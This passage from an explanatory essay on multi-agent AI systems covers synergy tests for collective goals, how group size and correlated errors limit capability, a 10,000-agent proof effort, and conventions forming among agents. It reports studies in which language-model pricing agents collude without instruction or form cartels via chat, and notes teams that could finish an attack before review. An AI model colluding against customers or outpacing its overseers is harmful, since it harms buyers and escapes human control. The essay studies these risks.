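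Agents with identical strategies get stuck. If the target is 137 and all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130. If they all go up to 14, it is 140, and they can alternate between the two totals forever. They could win if seven guessed 14 and three guessed 13, but that requires agents with the same information to behave differently.

Riedl's measure distinguishes several ways in which parts can carry information about a whole. Two thermometers in the same room are *redundant*, because either one is enough to know the temperature. Two switches that control the same staircase lamp are *synergistic*. If the lamp is on only when the switches are in opposite positions, one switch alone reveals nothing about the lamp, while both together reveal everything. There is also *unique* information, which only one part carries. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the total is

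I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic,

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the sources reduces uncertainty about the target.

One of the tests looks at pairs of agents, to see whether their guesses together predict their next guesses in a way that neither agent's guess does alone. Another uses the group's error V, the difference between the total and the target. It takes how well the error in round t predicts the next error, and subtracts how well each agent's guess X predicts it separately:

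I(V<sub>t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ I(X<sub>k,t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>),

with k running over the ten agents. A positive result means that the whole contains information about its own future that the parts, taken one by one, don't account for. A further test measures how well the guesses of three agents together predict the next error, which indicates whether the group has settled into a stable pattern. Riedl compared all these scores with scores from shuffled data to filter out coincidences. He also used a separate statistical model to check whether particular agents consistently guessed higher or lower than others.

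Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The Plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The Persona prompt added a short character description, such as an engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told each agent to think about what the others might guess, what roles they might be playing and how to complement them. He calls it the "theory of mind" prompt, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds.

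| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Guesses of three agents predict the next error | no | no | yes |
| Differences between agents | mostly noise and drift | stable | stable and complementary |

Personas were enough to produce stable differences between the agents, but only the theory-of-mind prompt produced stable roles that also fitted together. Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group. No agent received a set role, so the agents worked out the division of labour themselves, without exchanging messages. However, the prompt told them to look for roles and to complement the group, so the result isn't evidence that such roles emerge without encouragement.

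Some of the evidence is also fragile. In the test based on the group's error, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant result, no more than chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence for that kind of synergy comes from pooling all the groups. In one stricter analysis, Riedl compared the groups with simple programs that follow the feedback but don't coordinate, and only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy beyond this baseline. Those groups failed the test when he corrected for time trends instead. The three prompts also led to similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, which suggests that a group needs different roles as well as a common direction.

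Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The share of groups with significant differences between agents rose from 68% under the Plain prompt to 86% under the theory-of-mind prompt with Llama 3.1 70B, and from 64% to 86% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had such differences in at least 80% of groups under every prompt but never solved more than 14% of its games, so agents can differ consistently without working together.

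Synergy also differs from agency, so a low synergy score doesn't rule out a collective agent. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that identical or perfectly synchronised parts can only be redundant. A thousand copies of one agent all pushing in the same direction would have no synergy, though an observer could predict them very well as a single agent. Even when a group's synergy score is high, the score doesn't identify a goal.

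### What the tests cannot yet do

Neither approach is ready for a network of thousands of AI agents. According to Riedl and Rosas, the full decomposition of information becomes unmanageable with six or more parts, so researchers measure pairs or trios instead. These measurements miss patterns that only appear in larger sets, and the number of trios still grows quickly, from 120 for ten agents to about 166 million for a thousand. An operator might first narrow the search to clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The voting experiment included 1,000 citizens, but their utilities followed a known formula, which nobody has for a language model. *Superminds Test* (2026) is meant for societies of up to millions of agents, but it measures whether a group does better than its best member, which a group can do without having a goal of its own.

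The tests also need a candidate goal. Riedl knew what his groups were supposed to achieve, and Jørgensen and colleagues chose the form of the countries' utilities. An investigator who finds a suspicious network doesn't have this information, and many goals may fit the same behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything and be able to design the agent's environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to new situations. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits a system. This doesn't rule out a behavioural criterion,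 which is meant to measure only fit, but two investigators using different models could still disagree about whether the same network is an agent.

A shared goal is also hard to distinguish from a shared instruction. Riedl's prompts told every agent that its goal was to help the group reach the number, so each agent may simply have followed its own copy of the instruction. The difference matters for control because rewriting the instruction should remove a goal that exists only there, while a goal that the agents maintain through their exchanges might survive. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) argues that when agents communicate, an agent's original task can't fully explain what it does, because other agents also give it assignments and create commitments. Behaviour alone may not show whether agents share a goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that two AI instances can act alike while pursuing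 different goals, or act differently while pursuing the same one.

One way to investigate is to give the agents instructions that don't mention the group. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), the agents have no way to send messages, and their prompts present a shared store of notes as a private convenience for each agent's own work. The study also distinguishes notes that contain information about their writer from notes that change what their reader does. Only the second kind could connect the agents' choices. An investigator could also change the instructions of a few agents and watch how the others respond. If the others carried on as before, a shared instruction would be enough to explain the group's behaviour. If they compensated for the change and kept the group working towards the same outcome, that would be better evidence of a group-level goal,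 though agents with separate copies of the same goal might compensate too.

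## How much a group can do beyond its members

A group can be more capable than its members without being a collective agent. In Spera's model, members combine their different capabilities into new ones. A group of identical copies can also outperform a single copy by making more attempts, catching more mistakes and working on several parts of a task at once. Simple formulas give the size of each gain and the conditions for it.

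### Repeated attempts

Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of problem with probability p, and n copies each try once, independently of one another. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A hundred copies of an agent with p = 0.02 have an 87% chance of at least one success, and 228 copies have a 99% chance. A developer might reasonably call a single copy incapable, because it fails 49 times out of 50. One agent that tries a hundred times does as well as a hundred copies, though it takes longer.

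A success among a hundred attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. For some tasks this is easy, because a password either opens an account or doesn't. For others, such as advice on a company's strategy, nobody may know for years which answer was right. A checker that makes mistakes also removes much of the gain. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Then the share of accepted answers that are right is

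0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%.

If the checker accepted only one wrong answer in a thousand, the share would be 95%. Improving the checker can help a group more than adding members. Limiting the number of attempts makes the group less likely to succeed. If an account locks after five wrong passwords, an attacker with a 2% chance per guess has about a 10% chance of getting in.

### Checking at each step

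Long tasks are difficult because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 steps without an error.

Now suppose a perfect checker examines every step, and a group may make up to three independent tries at each. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which has probability 0.05³ = 0.000125. The whole task then succeeds with probability

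(1 − 0.05³)²⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

Three tries at the whole task, with a check only at the end of each try, would give about a 74% chance of success. Checking each step also takes less work, because most steps pass the first time and the group carries out only about 21 steps on average.

Real checkers can be much worse than this, as in Barrak's chain of agents, where most early errors survived. The tries may also not be independent. A 5% failure rate might mean that every attempt at a step has a 5% chance of failing, or that one step in twenty is of a kind the model always gets wrong. In the second case, extra tries don't help, and the success rate stays at 36%.

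### Dividing the work

A group can also save time by working in parallel. Let s be the share of a task that agents can't divide. If n agents split the rest evenly, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a task that a single agent must do limits how much faster a group can finish the whole task. Suppose a report takes one agent ten hours, including one hour for a final edit that a single agent must do. The fraction of the work that can't be shared, s, is then 0.1. Ten agents finish about 5.3 times sooner, a hundred agents 9.2 times sooner, and ten thousand agents just under 10 times sooner. The speedup can't exceed 1/s = 10, because the final edit still takes an hour.

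The formula leaves out the time agents spend keeping one another informed. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while ten thousand form about 50 million, so agents in a large group can't all talk to one another. Economists allow for such losses by treating n workers as equal to n^λ workers who never get in each other's way, with λ usually between 0 and 1. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimated λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, close to what economists find for human teams. At those values, a hundred agents work about 10 to 25 times as fast as one.

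Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which the same newsletter describes, are consistent with this. The largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead of ten or thirty after two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. The extra agents mainly made the work faster, which can still matter for safety because a group that finishes an attack in two hours may be done before anyone reviews its first steps.

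### Why copies of one model gain less

When a task has no checker, a group can average its members' estimates or take a vote. This works well if their errors are independent, because the errors tend to cancel out. Copies of one model, however, were trained on the same data and are likely to make the same errors.

Suppose n agents each estimate a number. Their errors have the same variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error is then

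(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For m agents with independent errors, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation r | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of r = 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent agents, and no number of copies is worth more than 1/r. The formula is exact for averages and approximate for votes. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a thousand independent voters is almost always right, but the majority of about ten independent voters, or of a thousand copies with r = 0.1, is right only around 75% of the time.

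Repeated attempts also help less when their results are correlated. In the extreme case, a model with a 2% success rate always solves the same 2% of problems and no others, so a hundred copies still solve 2%. A group can lower the correlation by including different models or giving its members different information. Correlation matters less when each member has its own piece of work. A thousand copies that each search a different company's files for a known weakness can cover a thousand companies, even if they would all miss the same unfamiliar weakness.

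### Teams and single agents with equal compute

Most of these formulas ignore the resources agents use to exchange messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) accounted for them in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence, by giving teams and single agents the same instructions, tools and compute budget. A team's discussions therefore left less compute for its work. The study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one way of organising agents and one of six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the teams had at most four agents.

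Besides the single agent, there were four ways of organising the work:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and their outputs are simply joined together.
- In a centralised team, one agent hands out subtasks, then checks and combines the results.
- In a decentralised team, all agents debate with one another in several rounds.
- A hybrid team has a central organiser and some direct messages between the other agents.

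An earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the results for each benchmark. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate, so a rise of 80.8% in financial analysis means the rate went from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
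| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Crafting in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent in web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%), but teams did 0.3% worse on average across all benchmarks and team types.

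The structure of the task explains much of the difference. In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and the organiser then combines their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each step depends on the previous one. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Only the third agent was necessary, and the messages used up budget the agents needed for thinking.

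The independent teams lost to a single agent on four of the six benchmarks. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that a checker picks out the best answer, so it doesn't apply to these teams, whose answers were never compared.

Kim and colleagues found that the single agent's success rate was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Above about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to improve performance, because there is little left to gain and the messages between agents still add overhead. On the software and command-line benchmarks, which they used for validation, this threshold correctly predicted a team's effect in 94% of configurations. They call it a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law. A success rate below the threshold doesn't guarantee that a team will help, as the centralised teams' result on command-line tasks shows.

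This finding is slightly worrying for limited systems, because deliberately weakening an agent lowers its success rate, perhaps into the range where a team can make up some of the loss. The equal budget also makes the study a better guide to efficiency than to danger, since an attacker with a hundred times the compute may not mind wasting most of it. The study also used models from 2025, and OpenAI has since trained newer ones to work with other agents.

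Later evidence is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (June 2026) reported that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. In September, according to Understanding AI, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams beat single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. The team completed one task that no single agent did. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way, as expected from the arithmetic of step checking.

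### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a far larger group. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI announced on 8 September that its agents had proved that the speed can grow without limit if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

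The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. OpenAI's staff asked some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to disprove it. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, a similar question about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution. During the run, the staff also switched the agents to a newer version of the model and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

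The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it reached its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes. That is about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents probably spent most of their effort on their own work rather than on messaging each other. People did some of the coordination by deciding where to put the agents and which ideas to spread.

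Nobody knows how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI did not repeat the effort with a smaller group. Noam Brown, a multi-agent researcher there, said in an interview covered by Understanding AI that he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit and most of the rest to the new model. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI's mathematical papers describe no method, as *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out.

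The origin of the approach is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same questions, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the method. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour about their work prompted its effort but denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release. If the agents got the central idea from outside, the group's own contribution was smaller.

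After the agents finished the proof, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but that it still had to hold up to further scrutiny. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem.

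The Lean code may also prove less than the written argument at some points. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) identifies an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the written proof whose Lean version is weaker. Lean's check of the code therefore doesn't automatically cover every step of the 165-page written proof, though this doesn't show that the theorem is false or that the Lean proof fails.

*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) noted that the theorem had no independent, refereed verification by 12 September and does not settle what happens when no outside force acts on the fluid. For official recognition, Clay's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a proof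 for a fluid without an outside force, but Hindustan Times reported later that month that nobody outside their team had yet confirmed it.

OpenAI's proof, even if entirely correct, comes from mathematics, which is close to the best case for a large group. A long proof divides into smaller results, a computer can check them, and a failed attempt harms nobody. Most work in companies has none of these advantages. Some kinds of hacking come close to mathematics in this respect, because an intruder knows at once whether a break-in has worked.

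### When more sophisticated agents do worse together

In the cases so far, the agents were working on the same task. Agents that compete for something scarce can do worse as a group when each becomes more sophisticated. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested this with seven small language models that repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, such as charging stations for electric cars. The resource could serve C agents at a time, with C between 1 and 6. If no more than C agents tried to use it, those that tried won the round. If more did, the system overloaded and those that held back won.

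The agents didn't know the capacity and couldn't negotiate. Each model used the numbers of users in recent rounds to predict the next number. Depending on its "disposition", an agent tended to follow this prediction or do the opposite. Johnson compared five populations, the simplest of which had identical agents that chose at random. The others added learning from wins and losses, a mix of different models, or both. In the most sophisticated population, agents with similar dispositions could also form groups, which Johnson calls tribes.

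The outcome depended on C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents. When C/N was below about 0.5, the simplest population overloaded the resource least. Above that, the populations with both different models and learning did best, with almost no overloads. Individual agents can do very well while the group fails. When there was room for only one agent, the population with tribes overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, yet the agents that followed their predictions won 84.2% of their rounds.

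Compared with a population that had the same models and learning but no tribes, tribes made outcomes worse when the resource was plentiful but better when it was scarce. The seven agents usually split into two opposing tribes of three and one agent on its own. Agents in the same tribe tend to act together, so the split kept the blocks of agents that acted together small. Without tribes, nothing limited the size of these blocks, and demand could swing more widely.

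Johnson gave the simplest population an advantage by setting each agent to use the resource with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, so that average demand matched capacity. With seven agents and room for one, this rule overloads the resource in about 26% of rounds. With room for five, the figure is about 36%, far higher than for the sophisticated populations. The experiment therefore shows that a simple rule fitted to the capacity can beat agents that try to outguess one another, but not that less intelligent agents coordinate better in general. "Intelligence" here mostly means variety, learning and grouping.

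The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Johnson argues that small devices will run models like these, and cites work by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a study of eight language models, found a similar pattern without scarcity. The models had instructions to maximise the group's revenue, and helping one another carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information for no gain. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, and explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that had failed for lack of skill.

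These failures offer some reassurance that a group won't pursue a harmful goal effectively, but they depend on incentives and instructions that someone can change. They offer none when the overload itself causes the harm, for example when medical devices on a hospital ward block one another's alerts.

### Whether capability grows with the population

If groups gain from having more members, falling costs could make them much more capable even if the underlying models stopped improving. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss this as one of four ways AI might go from human-level general intelligence to superintelligence, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people. The other three are scaling up existing systems, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself.

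They extrapolate from recent trends. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of it. Together, these trends increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year. If all three lasted another decade, ten billion copies of an AI system could run for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Even if spending did not grow, they estimate that the compute cost of a given workload would fall by a factor of at least four a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about a quarter of a million in six years.

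The number of copies is an extrapolation, and what they could do together is conjecture. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities would grow in proportion to effective compute, or whether each further improvement would need several times as much compute as the last. The formulas also give very different answers. If ten billion copies voted on a question and their errors had a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to only ten independent voters. If they divided a task, they would work between a hundred thousand and ten million times as fast as one copy, provided that Ord's estimate of λ still applied and almost no part of the task had to be done in sequence. Nobody has tested whether λ stays the same in groups anywhere near that size.

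## How coordination and collusion arise without instruction

A group can use its combined abilities only if its members coordinate. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, people did some of the coordinating. But agents can also coordinate without being told to. They may settle on a convention, learn from repeated interactions that competing doesn't benefit them, or make the same choice because they are copies of one model.

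### How a convention forms

A convention is a rule that people follow because others follow it, such as driving on the right. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tests whether language models form conventions when they play a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten, without seeing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Then another random pair plays.

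A typical population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent's prompt contained the results of its last five games and an instruction to maximise its own points, but no mention that the agent belonged to a population. The agents therefore had a reason to match their current partner, but none to seek agreement across the whole group.

The agents still agreed on a letter. With two letters to choose from, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match in their first game and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A letter with a small lead produces more matches, so more agents keep it and the lead grows. With ten letters, agents running on three of the four models shared a letter by about round 15. Populations of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

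In some cases, one letter was more likely to win than the other. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they picked the two almost equally often in their first two games but picked M 56% of the time in the third. An agent that had tried M and then Q without a match went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had tried Q and then M, also without a match, went back to Q only 45% of the time. These differences add up over many games, and a developer who tested single agents with no history would miss them. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that group interaction can also suppress or reverse a bias that individual agents have.

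To test how stable a convention is, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always played the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to convert the population ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% figure comes from populations of 48, where it amounts to a single agent. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their convention without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

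*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found equally large differences using a mathematical model of large populations, based on four small open models. For one pair of conventions, a committed group of 3% could convert a population of DeepSeek agents, but converting it back took more than 63%. For some other pairs, no committed group was large enough. An operator therefore can't rely on a general rule, such as that a population is safe if fewer than a tenth of its members are hostile.

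### Agreement among a thousand agents

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed even the reward for matching. Half of the agents start with one meaningless option, such as k, and half with another, such as z. One agent at a time receives a list of the others' current choices and replies with the option it supports. It has no memory, and the list leaves out its own previous choice.

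Let m be the lead of option k, meaning the number of agents supporting k minus the number supporting z, divided by the total n. For nearly all of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses k is close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random. If 30 of 50 agents support k, then m = 0.2, and an agent with β = 3 chooses k 77% of the time.

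When the lead is small, tanh(βm) is roughly βm. Agents then choose k with probability ½(1 + βm), while k's current share is ½(1 + m). If β is above 1, agents choose the leading option more often than its current share would predict, and the lead grows. If β is below 1, the lead shrinks.

Complete agreement requires more, because in a large group somebody is likely to dissent. In a unanimous group, each agent dissents with a probability of about e<sup>−2β</sup>, so the expected number of dissenters is below one if

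β > ½ ln n.

This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β also falls as the group grows, so groups above a certain size practically never agree. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size in the study. But the evidence at that size is limited. The preprint's graph of how long groups took to agree includes only one run with 1,000 agents, using GPT-4 Turbo.

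*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. Agents recognise a clear majority in a list of any length, but they misjudge a narrow one when the list is long. If so, adding a tally to the prompt might lift the limit. De Marzo and colleagues argue that the limit is not simply a counting problem, because the models counted about equally well in short and long lists when counting was their only task.

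The study's equation also describes how atoms in a magnet line up. The equation predicts the group's behaviour without assigning the group a goal, so such agreement is poor evidence of a collective agent. The agreement isn't collusion either, because nobody loses by it. De Marzo says in Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026) that the results show "a basic ingredient" of cooperation but don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

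A follow-up gave the options meaning. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from cats versus dogs to rival views on immigration. Agents now often preferred one side, so the formula needs a bias h:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

A bias of h = 0.2 affects an agent as much as a lead of 20 percentage points. A group can stay on the side its members are biased against if β is above 1 and

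|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

The right-hand side is 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3. A group can therefore resist a stronger bias when its agents follow the majority more strongly.

About 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition with Google's Gemma 3 27B and with a small Gemini model, and about 30% did with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. In one test with Gemma, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and changed the group's view on how to classify gender, and the new view persisted after the stubborn agents left. In some other cases, a share of stubborn agents below 10% was enough. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

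These agents had no memory, but the group's current opinions served as its memory, which is another way a group can make up for its members' limits. But "misalignment" in this study only means departing from the view the group would reach from an even split. The agents only stated opinions and did not act on them, and their prompt contained little besides the opinions of others.

### When colluding pays

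A shared convention benefits everyone who follows it, but each member of a price-fixing group can gain for a while by undercutting the others. The prospect of losing future profits may prevent this.

Suppose a seller earns N in each round if both compete, C if both collude, and D if it defects by undercutting a rival that is still colluding, with D > C > N. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a unit of profit in the next round relative to one now. It is lower if the seller is impatient or the dealings may soon end. Suppose also that after any defection both sellers compete forever. A seller that keeps colluding receives

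C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ),

and a seller that defects receives

D + δN/(1 − δ).

Colluding is at least as good if C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, which means

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With N = 10, C = 15 and D = 22, the threshold is 7/12, or about 0.58. At δ = 0.6, colluding is worth 37.5 and defecting is worth 37. At δ = 0.5, colluding is worth 30 and defecting is worth 32, so a seller would defect.

Software can make this condition easier to meet. If the rival needs three rounds to notice the lower price, the defector earns D three times, and the threshold rises to about 0.84. A program that checks prices constantly removes this delay. Frequent price changes also bring δ close to 1, because the next round comes sooner. If prices change daily, even a seller that values next year's profit half as much as this year's has a δ of 0.998.

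Adding sellers makes collusion harder. Suppose n identical sellers share a market equally, competition would leave them no profit, and a defector can briefly take all the customers. Collusion then requires a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.9 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand. Threats of retaliation are therefore a more plausible source of collusion in small groups than in large swarms.

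The sellers must also be able to tell when one of them has defected. A record of the previous round's prices is enough, since a seller can charge the high price if everyone did so last time and compete otherwise. Removing an agent's memory won't prevent this strategy if the market displays past prices.

### Experiments with pricing agents

The condition shows when collusion can last, but not how sellers could start colluding without an agreement. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can collude this way. Their programs used Q-learning, which the American Antitrust Institute (2025) describes as learning to make the best decisions through trial and error. Such a program keeps an estimate of how much each action will eventually earn in each situation. If the situation includes recent prices, the program can learn that undercutting leads to lower profits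 in later rounds.

The programs couldn't communicate, yet they came to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, a temporary price war followed, and then both gradually returned to the high price. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the stability of such prices depends on when the sellers move and what they can observe, as the condition for collusion would suggest.

Language models seem to need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without instructions to collude. The researchers also tested the agents in situations that did not come up in normal play, and found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. In the formula, this concern corresponds to the fall from C to N after a defection.

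Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt also substantially changed how far prices rose. A company could therefore cause collusive pricing by accident, through a sentence its lawyers would have no reason to question. This result also makes "without instruction" harder to define. Nobody told the agents to collude, but their prompts influenced how they competed, and their training data probably included much human advice on avoiding price wars.

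Later results are mixed. Neves and Bussmann, writing in Stanford Computational Antitrust, again found that two language-model sellers kept prices above the competitive level without being explicitly told to. Bagaria, Wai and colleagues ran a small experiment for a consultancy, *Experimental Evidence on How Gen AI Pricing Agents Compete—or Collude—Without Human Input*, and found that advanced agents can price competitively. They concluded that the risk of collusion depends heavily on conditions such as how sophisticated the agents are and how often they interact.

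Sellers can also collude without fixing a price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied firms that decide how much of several products to sell. According to *Institutional AI*, firms with lasting memory divided the market by specialising, though they couldn't message one another. *Institutional AI* also cites work by Affonso (2026) on collusion between shopping platforms and their sellers. Each side separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents, and the two strategies reinforced each other at the customers' expense.

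Agents that can talk to each other may collude by explicit agreement. In a simulated auction in the forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat to form cartels. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63, the highest price that would still sell, and not undercut one another. Nobody had told the agents to collude, but their only goal was to maximise their own total profit over the session, and the prompt described them as pure execution algorithms. The experiment is weak evidence of what agents would do if their instructions also told them to obey competition law.

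Most of these experiments simulate a market with a few sellers who never change, the conditions in which collusion is easiest to sustain. In a real market, new sellers can enter, and existing sellers can mistake a fall in demand for the effect of a rival's price cut.

### What copies of one model can do without communicating

Copies of one model might collude even if they never meet again. Take the same profits as before, and suppose that a seller earns 4 if it colludes while the other defects. If the other seller's choice had nothing to do with its own, defecting would always be better, because it would bring 22 instead of 15, or 10 instead of 4. But if both sellers use the same model, they may choose alike. Let q be the probability that they do. An agent that takes this into account expects

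15q + 4(1 − q) from colluding and 10q + 22(1 − q) from defecting.

Colluding is better if q is above 18/23, or about 0.78. The agents can collude without exchanging messages or threatening future punishment, because each can use its own reasoning to predict the other's.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of an action, an agent should defect because its choice doesn't cause the other's. Under evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the other's, it should collude when q is high enough.

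Copies can also collude without reasoning about each other. *Collusive Pricing Under LLM* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents a theoretical model of two sellers that take advice from the same language model. One parameter describes the language model's leaning towards high prices, and another describes how closely its output follows that leaning. For example, if the language model leans towards a high price and each copy follows the leaning 95% of the time, both sellers will charge the high price about 90% of the time. An investigator would find no messages or agreement between them.

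The naming game offers some direct evidence of such matching. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, the agents overwhelmingly picked A in their first game, when they had no history to go by. Two copies could therefore match without exchanging anything. But this depends on the options. With a list of ten letters that did not include A, two of the four models had no detectable initial preference, so two copies of either model would match in about one first game in ten, the rate expected by chance.

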